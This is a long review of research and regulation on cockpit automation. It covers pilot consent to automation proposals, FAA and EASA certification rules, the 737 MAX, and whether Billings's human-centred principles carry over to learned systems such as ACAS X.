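Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. This is a sensible default, but the best choice depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much each kind of display helps when it is right. Suppose that, compared with having no aid, correct information from either display gains one point, a wrong description loses one, and a wrong command loses four. The status display is then better than no aid if it is right more than half the time, and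 the command display only if it is right more than 80 percent of the time. At 95 percent reliability, the status display averages 0.90 points and the command display 0.75. But if a correct command gained 1.5 points because it saved time, the command display would average about 1.2. These numbers are invented, and a designer would need to measure the real ones for each kind of emergency.

Telling pilots how far to trust the aid can also help. In a later simulator experiment, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice.

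### Can pilots tell what they are approving?

Billings worried that pilots would approve the automation's proposals out of habit. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied the related problem of whether pilots notice when something is wrong with a proposal. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, and the researchers varied time pressure and display design.

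*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A goal conflict is a problem with the clearance itself, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unexpected way.

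The pilots often missed conflicts of both kinds, especially when time was short, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worse with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, the 757's FMS deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but often the controller has only moved it to a parallel runway and still expects it to meet the restrictions. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), an Air Force paper that draws on a 1999 simulator study, explains that pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check for the effects they expect.

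Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the FMS page where they could have detected one error still missed it, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. In Christoffersen and Woods's terms, the automation was not observable even though the data were available.

One system in the 1999 study saved pilots some typing by loading clearances directly into the FMS and the mode control panel. But pilots who used it were less aware of their current altitude and less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above it. When the aircraft then climbed, they were slow to intervene or took the wrong action, such as troubleshooting an autopilot they assumed had failed. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to notice when the system did something inappropriate. Olson suggested that they had forgotten some of their training but did not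 yet have enough experience to make up for it.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots who put a lot of trust in air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts. Pilots with little trust in the automation were also worse, even though they might have been expected to check it more carefully. Telling pilots to be more suspicious of automation may therefore not be enough.

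These results show that a request for approval is a weak safeguard unless it tells the pilot what else will change. A second pilot may not add much protection because, according to research Olson cites, both pilots tend to have the same picture of the situation and so miss the same errors. The results don't show that management by consent is worse than the alternatives, because Olson and Sarter did not compare it with management by exception or with manual flight. They also put a conflict in every descent, so their results can't be used to estimate the rate at which pilots miss conflicts in airline service. The true rate could be higher, since pilots who meet one problem after another have reason to look for the next.

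### Calling a play

Olson also cites a survey of glass cockpit pilots in which more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation came from reprogramming it, and far fewer came from taking manual control. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a quicker way to give automation new instructions, based on a sports team's playbook. The players practice a set of named plays, so a single call can start a complicated maneuver.

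In automation, a play is an outline of a task that leaves some choices open. The operator calls it by name and either accepts the standard settings or fixes some of the details, and the automation works out the rest within those instructions. A crew whose destination has closed might call a "divert" play, exclude one airport, require 45 minutes of reserve fuel and leave the route and descent to the FMS. With more time, they might choose the airport and route themselves and delegate only the descent. The operator decides how much to delegate each time, whereas under management by consent the operator can only accept or reject a plan.

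In 2005 Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues published tests of a simple version of this idea, using a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised a team of up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. When participants could not predict whether the other side would attack or defend, they won more often and faster if they could call plays. They did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they rated their workload slightly higher.

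Another test compared flexible interfaces with more restricted ones. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight. One plausible explanation is that deciding how to give an instruction takes effort, and a busy person has no time for it. Airline crews direct only one aircraft, but they do much of their reprogramming when they are busiest.

### Preferring a system and performing well with it

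Researchers at NASA Ames later used plays in a simulation of flight following, in which people on the ground monitor airline flights and help to reroute them. In a study reported in 2017, Summer Brandt and colleagues compared two versions of a ground station. One had features for what NASA calls human-autonomy teaming, which let users call plays, see the reasons behind a recommended diversion and change how much weight the computer gave to each factor. The other lacked these features.

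Participants preferred the version with the teaming features. They said it reduced their workload and gave them enough awareness of the situation to do the job. These opinions are useful because people will have to use the system all day, but they don't show that participants chose better airports or noticed trouble sooner.

Pilots can like a tool and still make poor decisions with it. The pilots who tried the flight planning tool were also enthusiastic, and one told Layton and colleagues, "I wish we had something like this now." Yet eight of the 30 had chosen the poor route to San Antonio. Self-rated workload has a similar weakness, because a pilot who doesn't check a suggestion has less work to do than one who does.

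### Small groups and staged failures

Most groups in the pilot experiments had nine to 15 members, so the experiments could reveal only large effects. Researchers would need a little over 30 pilots per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the San Antonio case (10 percent of pilots choosing a poor route versus 40 percent). The differences of most interest in airline flying are probably much smaller. Airline pilots are expensive to recruit, which is one reason to have each pilot fly many approaches, as Sarter and Schroeder did.

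The experiments were also short. Layton's pilots had used the tool for about 90 minutes before the first case. After a year they might know where its suggestions were weak, or they might have seen so many good ones that they stopped checking them. A three-hour session can't show which would happen.

Despite these limits, some results agree with each other. Good suggestions helped pilots find efficient routes, and accurate information helped them handle ice. Both kinds of help did harm when wrong, and pilots coped better with an error when the aid described the problem and left the response to them. This matches the laboratory finding that, when automation fails, having more of it hurts performance most if it had taken over the choice of action. The evidence for directability is weaker because it comes mainly from a robot game and users' opinions.

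The drawbacks are mostly the extra time and attention these systems require. Sketching a route takes longer than accepting one, an informed approval takes longer than a quick one, and a flexible interface gives its user one more decision to make. Adding these tasks to a busy descent could cancel the benefit, and pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed more conflicts when they were short of time.

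Few of these experiments isolate observability or directability. The three versions of the flight planning tool, for example, differed both in who proposed the route and in how closely the pilot had to look at the map. A cleaner test would keep the automation and its errors the same and vary only what pilots could see of its reasoning or how they could change its plan. The comparison of instructor pilots with and without confidence updates comes closest to this for observability, and the pilots who received the updates stalled less often.

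## How far were the principles adopted in rules, cockpits and training?

Regulators adopted many of the principles, mainly in rules for approving new cockpit designs. The main rules took ten years or more to write, and they left most existing cockpits as they were. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) gives the fullest record of what happened to the 1996 recommendations. The working group consisted of specialists from the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities. It included insiders such as Woods, Sarter and Kathy Abbott, who had led the 1996 team and was one of the group's three chairs.

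The table follows the main recommendations. The last column describes the position in 2013 unless it mentions something later.

| 1996 recommendation | Rule or practice that followed | What remained undone |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new autopilot standard (Criteria-3) | US rule 25.1329, 2006 | The rule leaves out most of the FMS and does not reach back to aircraft already approved |
| Check designs for features that cause errors, and review human performance in certification (Criteria-1, Processes-2) | European rule CS 25.1302, 2006; US rule 25.1302, 2013 | No pass mark for errors; changed versions of old designs may escape |
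| Update the rule on warnings (Criteria-4) | US rule 25.1322, 2010 | The FAA later excused the 737 MAX from part of it |
| Write a guide for designers (Processes-1) | A recommended practice from SAE, an engineering society, by 2013 | Some manufacturers still called in human factors specialists late |
| Improve terrain awareness (SA-3) | Mandatory terrain warning equipment, 2000 | The group considered this complete |
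| Improve feedback from automation (SA-5) | Partly covered by 25.1302 | The group again asked for fewer, simpler modes and better feedback |
| Standardize controls and mode names (SA-6) | Work by industry committees | According to the group, this "isn't really being addressed" for airliners |
| Explain automation philosophies to pilots (AutomationMgt-1) | Written automation policies at many airlines by 2013 | Not all pilots received the explanation |
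| Collect precursors of accidents (Measures-1) | Voluntary reports, flight data programs and observers on ordinary flights by 2013 | Few data on trouble that pilots had prevented |
| Put human factors experts on certification teams (Knowledge-10) | The FAA had hired several by 2013 | The FAA had difficulty replacing those who left |

### The autopilot rule

According to Lacagnina (2006), the US design standard for autopilots dated from 1964 and did not cover autothrottles. The FAA's *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System* (1997) assigned its revision to an advisory committee. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004) proposed a new rule, and the final version took effect in May 2006, 12 years after the crash at Nagoya.

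The FAA cited Nagoya and the 1996 report among its reasons for *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), published in the Federal Register. It also cited a less serious accident from July 1996. An American Airlines MD-11 was descending on autopilot when the captain told the first officer to slow the descent. The aircraft pitched abruptly, at 2.3 times the force of gravity, and then oscillated, injuring four people. The NTSB asked that new autopilots not cause such upsets when a pilot moves the controls.

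The rule, 14 CFR 25.1329 (*Flight guidance system*, in the eCFR, the government's online copy), is part of the US airworthiness standards for airliners and larger business jets. Under it, the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when a crew applies an override force to the flight controls. A similar requirement covers the autothrottle, and pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force.

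The sentence about override would have ruled out the A300-600's original design, because an autopilot that trims the stabilizer almost to its limit while the pilot pushes against it is clearly a hazard. Unlike Airbus's modification, the sentence has no exception for low altitude. The rule leaves the method to the designer, who might make the autopilot disconnect or stop it from trimming while the pilot pushes. A pilot who pushes slightly too gently to disconnect the autopilot could still be in danger, and guidance from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists that case as a potential hazard to address.

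Other paragraphs address problems from earlier accidents. The automation must not guide the aircraft to an unsafe speed, as some older climb modes could. Both pilots must get a light and a sound when the autopilot disconnects. The cockpit must show the current mode and any change the automation makes by itself, and the position of a selector switch is not enough. The whole system must also "minimize flightcrew errors and confusion," which is a sensible aim, but the rule does not say how to measure it.

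The rule has a large gap, though, because the FAA defined the system to include the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director, but not flight planning, flight path construction or the other usual functions of an FMS. Vertical navigation, which depends on a path the FMS constructs, had produced the largest group of surprises in Sarter and Woods's survey. The rule requires manufacturers to display the active vertical mode, but not to make the computed descent easier to understand.

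The FAA estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years, but admitted it could not be certain that the new standards would have prevented the earlier accidents. Adopting the rule despite this uncertainty was reasonable, but the FAA's analysis did not show that the rule works.

Warnings have their own rule, 25.1322, which the FAA rewrote in 2010 to rank alerts by urgency and reduce false or unnecessary ones.

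### The human error rule

The 1996 team's broadest recommendation was that regulators examine whether a design leads crews into error. A working group of regulators and manufacturers drafted a rule in 2004, and EASA's *NPA No 15/2004* (2004) proposed it in Europe. It became European rule CS 25.1302 in 2006. The FAA adopted its own version in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), 17 years after the recommendation.

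The eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* applies to everything pilots use from their seats to operate the aircraft. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely do all the tasks the equipment is meant for, using each item alone and together with the others. Controls and information must be clear, and pilots must be able to reach them quickly enough when a task is urgent. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and pilots must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect.

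This is close to Billings's predictable, informative and error-tolerant automation, and the requirement about intervention comes close to directability. But the FAA declined to adopt his principle that the crew should be actively involved. The Air Line Pilots Association had asked for a rule that promoted active involvement, arguing that pilots who are kept busy with the aircraft detect failures sooner. The FAA answered that requiring involvement with every system might impose a significant workload. It agreed only that pilots should be able to understand the situation, detect failures and see when to intervene. The rule therefore requires that pilots be kept informed, but lets the designer and the airline decide how involved they are.

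The FAA's advisory circular of the same name (2013) describes an acceptable way to show compliance, though a manufacturer may propose another. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains the European guidance, which the FAA wrote its circular to match. For the A320, the manufacturer would first list the features that pilots interact with, including the knob that set either a rate or an angle of descent, and describe what each is for and which tasks depend on it. It would then judge how novel and complex each feature is and how closely it is tied to other systems. The knob should get extra scrutiny, because the FAA's own example of a complex control is "a knob with multiple control modes."

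Next, the manufacturer lists the rules that apply to the knob and proposes evidence for each. This could range from a comparison with an approved design to simulator trials with pilots, and the FAA expects more rigorous evidence for features that are more novel, complex or integrated. The manufacturer and the FAA are supposed to agree on this early, before the manufacturer spends money on a design that may not pass.

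The process might have revealed the problem with the knob, depending on the evidence they agreed on. The circular makes a trial like Johnson and Pritchett's more likely but does not guarantee one.

The circular also lets the manufacturer assume a trained and qualified crew, and the rule excludes errors of manual flying skill, as well as sabotage, recklessness and actions under threat. Excluding manual skill is understandable in a rule about equipment, but it means that if a highly automated cockpit causes pilots to lose practice, the rule does not require the manufacturer to address the resulting errors.

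Cessna called the criteria "highly subjective" and predicted that offices within the same agency would disagree about them. The FAA replied that disagreement comes from having no criteria, and that experience would refine the methods. Both were probably right. For equipment failures, guidance gives designers a target rate of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. There is no equivalent rate for how often a display may mislead a pilot, so the result depends heavily on who does the evaluation. Cessna also worried about waiting for the FAA's limited number of human factors specialists.

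The FAA claimed neither extra costs nor extra safety benefits for its version, because manufacturers already met the European rule or intended to. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, disputed this, saying that very few applicants had truly complied with the European rule.

### New rules and old designs

Garmin's explanation was that very few manufacturers had certified a completely new aircraft since 2006. Most projects changed an already approved aircraft, for example by fitting new engines or screens. A manufacturer can also keep building aircraft to an approved design after the rules have changed, and airliners stay in service for decades.

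When a manufacturer does change a design, another US rule, 21.101, determines which of the newer standards apply. A significant change must normally meet the current rules. The FAA listed four cases in which the manufacturer may keep to the older ones: the change is not significant, it does not affect the part in question, compliance would not contribute materially to safety, or compliance would cost too much for the benefit. The FAA said that minor changes to a flight deck would not have to meet 25.1302.

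There are good reasons for these exceptions. Requiring a full redesign every time an airline wanted a better radio would discourage useful improvements. Keeping the cockpit the same also lets pilots use existing habits, while a clearer design could confuse crews who fly both versions in the same week. But the exceptions apply to one change at a time, so a series of modest additions, each too small to require the current rules, can produce a cockpit that nobody would design from scratch. The 2013 working group reported a similar problem in older aircraft, where added features and retrofits had increased complexity and sometimes confused pilots.

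### What the 2013 study found

The joint FAA and industry study began in 2006 to update the 1996 report. The group expected to take about 30 months, according to Lacagnina, but did not publish until September 2013. Its report made 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

The working group had much better data than the 1996 team. It examined 26 accidents and 20 serious incidents that had occurred around the world since the 1996 report, and 734 confidential reports from US pilots and controllers. It also had summaries from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers sat in the cockpit and recorded errors. The group interviewed 11 airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organization.

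Mode confusion still occurred. Mode selection errors appeared in 27 percent of the 26 accidents, or seven accidents in about 13 years. Overconfidence in automation appeared in roughly a quarter, and investigators described pilots as out of the control loop in more than half. The group had chosen accidents that involved flight path management, so the percentages do not apply to accidents in general. They also can't show whether mode confusion had become more or less common since 1996, because the earlier team had not calculated comparable figures.

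The observers' notes help explain why the problem persisted. Airlines had responded to the 1996 report partly by training pilots to watch the modes, and some required them to call out every change. Yet the way crews used modes contributed to more than 40 percent of the poor ratings for automation use in both the climb and the descent. Making the callouts correctly did not fully protect crews. The best crews avoided trouble by working out in advance what a mode would do. Several airlines told the group that they had stressed the modes so much that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

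This supports Christoffersen and Woods's argument that pilots need to see what the automation will do next. A callout confirms that a pilot has read the display, but the pilot must still know how the mode will affect the flight over the next few miles. Crews with enough knowledge can work this out themselves, but designers could have made it easier for other crews.

Other problems from 1996 had eased. Terrain warnings and approaches with vertical guidance had significantly reduced the risk of flying a sound aircraft into the ground. Human factors specialists took part in design at most manufacturers, and airlines collected far more safety data. Pilots communicated with each other in a more orderly way, although communication failures still contributed to accidents.

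Manual flying had become a bigger concern. The group found weaknesses in how pilots recovered from stalls, managed speed and took over from the automation. Nearly every organization it interviewed suspected that manual flying skills were declining, but few had direct evidence because airlines don't usually measure them. In 1980, Wiener and Curry also had a plausible worry but little data.

For mode confusion, the group recommended better training and procedures in the near term, and fewer, simpler modes with clearer feedback in the longer term. That order is practical, since an airline can change a training course in months, while changing the cockpits across its fleet takes decades. But the 1996 team had already wanted better feedback and less complexity, and these design changes may never happen if regulators keep treating training as the first step.

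### Guidance and training after 2013

The working group wanted airlines to replace their automation policies with flight path management policies. An automation policy specifies which equipment pilots should use, while a flight path policy starts from the aircraft's intended path and speed and treats the autopilot as one way to achieve them. Pilots would be responsible for the path at all times, and airlines would identify suitable occasions for flying by hand.

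The FAA acted quickly on parts of this. In January 2013, before the final report came out, it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. It didn't publish full guidance until November 2022, nine years after the report, in an advisory circular that airlines aren't required to follow. The circular treated manual flying, the use of automated systems, monitoring and the management of speed and altitude as parts of flightpath management, much as the group had asked.

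The binding change was a training rule the FAA issued in November 2013. It requires airline pilots to practice recovering from full stalls and upsets in a simulator, and to practice slow flight, departures and arrivals by hand. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The study had little to do with this rule, which followed a fatal crash near Buffalo in 2009 and a law Congress passed in 2010. The rule does address several of the weaknesses the group found, though occasional simulator practice is not the same as flying by hand regularly.

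The FAA has therefore addressed manual skill mainly through training. But the main remedy for a pilot who has trouble understanding an FMS descent is still to learn more about it.

### The 737 MAX as a test

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, 21 years after the human factors team's report. By then the FAA and EASA had adopted the human error rule, and Boeing had welcomed the US version. If the principles had become part of certification practice, someone should have asked what pilots would see and do when MCAS acted on a false reading.

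The autopilot rule did not apply to MCAS, because it covers override of an autopilot and MCAS works only when the autopilot is off. The rule's scope is defined by the equipment, although a pilot who feels the stabilizer moving against the column has much the same problem whichever system is moving it.

The human error rule is a closer match. Jetwhine's *MCAS Certification a Human Factors Failure* (2019), a blog post, compares the accidents with the aims of the FAA's circular and concludes that the cockpit did not help the crews detect and deal with MCAS's errors. This is a fair description of the cockpit but a less exact argument about the rule, because the circular is mainly about pilots' errors and the first error in both accidents came from a sensor. The requirement for predictable behavior is more relevant.

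In September 2019, the NTSB examined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it shouldn't. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading that would cause the movement and also set off a stall warning and other alerts. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to diagnose, not the several that the airline crews faced at once. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts a crew would face, and to develop better ways of testing assumptions about how pilots respond.

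A month later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review published its findings. The panel included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It found that the documents Boeing submitted had never presented MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It wanted regulators to assess how every change to an existing design affects the whole aircraft, counting the flight crew and maintenance crew as part of the system. This view of the system is very close to the joint cognitive system that Hollnagel and Woods had described. The panel also told the FAA to verify compliance with 25.1302 and the alerting rule thoroughly, and to employ more human factors staff, as the 1996 team had recommended.

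The MAX was also a modified version of a design that the FAA first approved in 1967. Boeing persuaded the FAA that meeting all of the newer alerting rule would be impractical, so the MAX kept an older arrangement of warning lights without the central list of faults that most modern airliners have. Such a list is meant to help crews facing several conflicting alerts, though it is hard to say whether it would have saved either flight.

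Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It required the FAA to reexamine its assumptions about pilots' responses, to include pilots with varied experience when evaluating new designs, and to review with other countries' regulators the treatment of changed aircraft. It also barred the FAA, after two years, from approving any new airliner without a modern alerting system.

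Congress later relaxed that last requirement. Two further versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived in December 2022, so Congress lifted the deadline for aircraft already in the approval process. It instead required improvements to the MAX, including another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. As a result, the newest 737s will have an alerting system that the law would forbid on a new design. This compromise may be defensible, because pilots move between versions of the MAX and a different alerting system in one of them could itself cause errors.

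The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) set common criteria for analyzing the safety of systems, including flight controls, partly to reduce the risk from new flight control technology. As of June 2026, the FAA's autopilot rule had not changed since 2006, and its provision on override still did not cover automation outside the autopilot, such as MCAS.

### Absorbed or only repeated?

One reading of this history, which has plenty of support, is that the principles became accepted language while cockpits stayed hard to understand. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, a MITRE review of research from 1970 to 2000, reports that Elwyn Edwards asked in 1977 whether pilots control an aircraft less well when a failure suddenly hands it back to them, and what would happen to the skills of pilots who had never flown older equipment. The 2013 group raised both concerns again.

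Gawron wants designers of autonomous aircraft to apply these lessons "lest we repeat the mistakes of the past," but her review doesn't show that designers have lost them. She also describes benefits of automation and cites a 1998 Australian survey in which airline pilots did not think automation had gone too far, though they reported trouble selecting and keeping track of modes.

The opposite reading is that the industry absorbed the lessons. In 2013, the working group described commercial aviation as the safest it had ever been. An autopilot like the A300-600's could not pass certification today, and manufacturers have to consider pilots' errors before they can sell a new design. On this view, mode confusion is still a nuisance, but the system handles it well.

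Falling accident rates don't show which of these readings is right, partly because airlines were also retiring older aircraft, installing terrain warnings, improving training and beginning to learn from flight data at the same time.

The relevant accidents are also still too rare, as they were in 1996, to be a reliable measure of a reform's effect. The working group's 26 accidents in about 13 years average two a year worldwide. If a reform halved that rate, there might be ten accidents in the five years before it and five in the five years after. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time even if the reform had done nothing.

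Pilots also hide the effects of poor design, as Christoffersen and Woods had argued. The working group found that pilots regularly deal with risks before they lead to accidents, and that the aviation system relies on this. Observers recorded aircraft malfunctions on 20 percent of ordinary flights, nearly all of which ended normally. The group also noted that a very low accident rate makes it hard to show that any further safety rule is worth its cost.

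The evidence fits the second reading better for override and how manufacturers develop new aircraft, and the first better for modes and the FMS, where regulators have mostly asked pilots to learn more. The MAX shows that even a written requirement has little effect if nobody tests the crew and the automation together under a realistic failure.

Observations of ordinary flights would measure progress better than accidents do. Suppose crews experience mode confusion about once in 150 flights, as the survey of 145 airline pilots suggested. A sample of 9,155 flights would contain about 61 cases, and a second sample of the same size would contain about 31 if the rate had halved. That difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Observers would miss some confusion that pilots kept to themselves, but if they missed a similar share each time, the comparison would still show whether cockpits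 and training had improved.

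## Do the principles hold for systems that learn from data?

Billings and the researchers of the 1990s studied automation whose rules engineers had written by hand. After the Strasbourg crash, anyone with the manuals could work out why the same two digits gave a gentle descent in one mode and a steep one in the other. A learned system learns its behavior from data or simulated experience, and even its engineers may not find a rule that explains what it did.

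### Written, learned and computed behavior

Suppose a manufacturer wants an autopilot that levels off at a selected altitude. An engineer writing it by hand decides how close to the altitude it should start leveling off and how quickly it should change the pitch. The engineer also names this stage "altitude capture", and the name appears on the flight display. An engineer training the autopilot instead builds a simulator and a reward that subtracts points for overshooting the altitude or jolting the passengers. A program then adjusts the numbers in a neural network over many simulated flights to raise the score. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may level off more smoothly than the hand-written autopilot, but it has no altitude capture mode for an instructor to teach pilots.

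Hand-written automation can be hard to understand too. According to Gawron's summary, Vakil and Hansman counted the independent paths through the automation of four Boeing airliners and found extremely high counts for mode transitions. The 93 pilots they surveyed had trouble with the same transitions.

Written rules also fail in situations their writers overlooked. According to Gawron, the DC-9 suppresses its windshear warning for seven seconds while the flaps are moving. In July 1994 an aircraft approaching Charlotte met severe windshear at 275 feet while its flaps were moving, and crashed. Once somebody finds such a rule, an engineer can change it and foresee most of the consequences. A learned policy may have a similar gap because its training included too few examples of a situation, and no line of code shows where the gap is. Endsley (2023) points out in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*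 that even the developers may not know which features of a situation the system relies on.

Engineers might fix the gap by retraining, but that can also change what the policy does in unrelated situations. Some learned systems could keep learning in service, but a manufacturer can instead freeze the network after training and release new versions like any other software. Pilots already have trouble with software versions, as they did at one airline whose 737-300s had three versions of the FMS.

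ACAS X, the successor to the collision avoidance system TCAS, falls between hand-written and learned systems. TCAS warns crews of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision is likely. It follows hand-written rules, which had become too complex to adapt easily, according to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020). ACAS X instead uses a table of numbers that a computer calculated in advance. The FAA calls this "optimized resolution logic."

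*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes how engineers produce the table. They treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action chosen. The state typically includes the speeds and relative position of the two aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories. The engineers divide the states into a grid and assign a cost to each bad outcome. The computer then works backward in time, calculating the expected cost Q of each action *a* in each state *s*:

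Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here C is the immediate cost and P is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The last term assumes the system will choose the lowest-cost action a′ from there on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineers set a penalty of 10,000 points for a collision and 3 for an advisory, since needless advisories distract pilots. In one state, the chance of a collision is 5 in 10,000 if the system gives no advisory and 1 in 10,000 if it advises a climb. The expected penalty is 5 without the advisory and 1 + 3 = 4 with it, so the system advises a climb. If the engineers raised the penalty for an advisory to 5, the expected penalty for advising a climb would be 6, and the system would give no advisory. One such change can alter the advice in states throughout the table.

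The sensors can't determine the aircraft's state exactly. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that ACAS X accounts for this uncertainty when it consults the table, while the optimization accounts for uncertainty about what the aircraft will do next.

ACAS X resembles a learned system in that no engineer chose the advice for each state. But the optimization uses a model of aircraft motion that engineers supplied, and the table is fixed before the flight. The table also has to be fairly small. Five variables with 20 levels each make 3.2 million states, which a computer can check one by one. Twenty such variables would make about 10²⁶ states, and checking a billion per second would take more than three billion years. A network that takes camera images has far more than 20 inputs.

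### In service, in trials and in research

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, is in service. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that it is replacing the older system on commercial aircraft, after approval for European airspace in March 2025. The European Union (2025) requires larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of the old logic, but exempts unmanned aircraft. Europe's ATM Master Plan schedules full operation for the end of 2035, so both kinds of logic will be in use for years, and pilots will get the same alerts and displays from each.

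Other versions are at earlier stages. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Pave the Way for Next Gen Collision Avoidance* (Ishara, 2026) reports that the FAA successfully tested ACAS X's ability to detect and avoid traffic on remotely piloted aircraft. The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, is a prototype. According to FlightGlobal, an FAA manager presented a simulation of it at an NTSB hearing on the 2025 collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter over the Potomac. In the simulation, the prototype gave the helicopter's crew a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the accident. The result is promising, but it comes from replaying a single accident.

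ACAS X could also change how closely controllers space aircraft, although it doesn't give them a learned tool. FlightGlobal describes ACAS Xa as essential to European and US plans to reduce this spacing, because TCAS is not compatible with those plans.

These approvals and trials concern computed tables, so they provide little evidence of how crews would work with a trained network. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) describes research on collision avoidance that uses a trained network. The neural-network icing aid that helped instructor pilots avoid stalls was also a research system, and the pilots used it only in a simulator.

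### Command, information and intent

Billings's case for command applies to trained networks as much as to written programs, because pilots who are responsible for a flight need to be able to overrule either. In 1991 Billings thought that something like HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001*, was "almost within our grasp technically," but he considered it unacceptable as long as people remained responsible for the outcome.

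Billings's other argument for human command, that computers could not match human flexibility, has held up less well. Software now learns in many more domains than it did in 1991, which weakens the claim that only a human could cope with an unforeseen failure. A designer would still have to show that a particular system handles emergencies better than a crew does.

Learned systems may make it harder to keep pilots involved. The more reliable and extensive automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to when they have to take over, a problem Endsley calls the automation conundrum. A learned system that took on more of the flight would leave the crew fewer real tasks. Billings cited Soviet researchers who found that cosmonauts on long missions grew intolerant of routine work but could still respond well to new and demanding tasks. If pilots are similar, giving them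 a few real decisions would keep them more involved than giving them more to watch.

Pilots also need information. A trained network can display its target altitude as easily as any other program, but its reasons are harder to display. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency, which shows what a system is doing and will do next, from explainability, which gives the reasons for an action, usually afterward. The committee expected people short of time to rely mainly on the display. The report cites an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which showing an agent's reasoning raised the rate of correct rejections of its advice by 12 percent, and also showing its uncertainty raised the rate by another 14 percent.

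Others are less hopeful about such information. The committee also cites Miller's argument that people in demanding situations are too busy to review it and should get it in training or debriefings instead. Woods reports a study in which AI explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and software. The two views are compatible, because a pilot who has no time to read why the system is unsure can still use a simple warning that it is.

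Understanding a learned system's intent includes knowing what its designers rewarded it for. A collision avoidance policy trained to avoid needless advisories will sometimes issue no advisory when another aircraft is fairly close. A pilot who doesn't know about that trade-off could mistake the silence for a failure.

### Can bounds replace prediction?

Predictability is the hardest of Billings's principles to apply to learned systems. His rule that pilots should treat unpredicted behavior as a fault works only if they can learn what correct behavior is. He wrote that as automation became more adaptive and intelligent, its range of behavior would widen, and pilots would find it harder to predict what it would do and to tell when it had gone wrong.

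Following his rule with a learned policy could lead to many needless interventions. Suppose one in 50 of the policy's surprises is a real error. A pilot who treats every surprise as a fault will take over 50 times for each real error, and some of the interrupted maneuvers will have been better than the pilot's own. But a pilot who gets used to letting surprises pass may let the real error pass too. Pilots also take over needlessly from hand-written automation, as when they interrupted an altitude capture that was working, but those pilots could at least study the rule afterward.

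Billings defined *predictable* as something that can be foretold from observation or experience, and by that definition optimized logic may be more predictable than written rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X had significantly better results than TCAS on reversals, in which the system tells the pilot to go one way and then the other. Pilots may therefore find ACAS X's advice steadier, even though nobody could memorize its logic table. However, the comparison used sets of encounters rather than years of airline service, and a pilot who rarely gets an advisory has little experience to predict from.

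ACAS X also suggests that limiting what a system can do may substitute for predicting what it will do. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories, plus "clear of conflict," meaning no action is necessary. A pilot can learn all of these without knowing exactly when each will appear. Billings wanted pilots to know both the normal behavior and the range of allowable behavior, and the fixed list meets the second half of that requirement.

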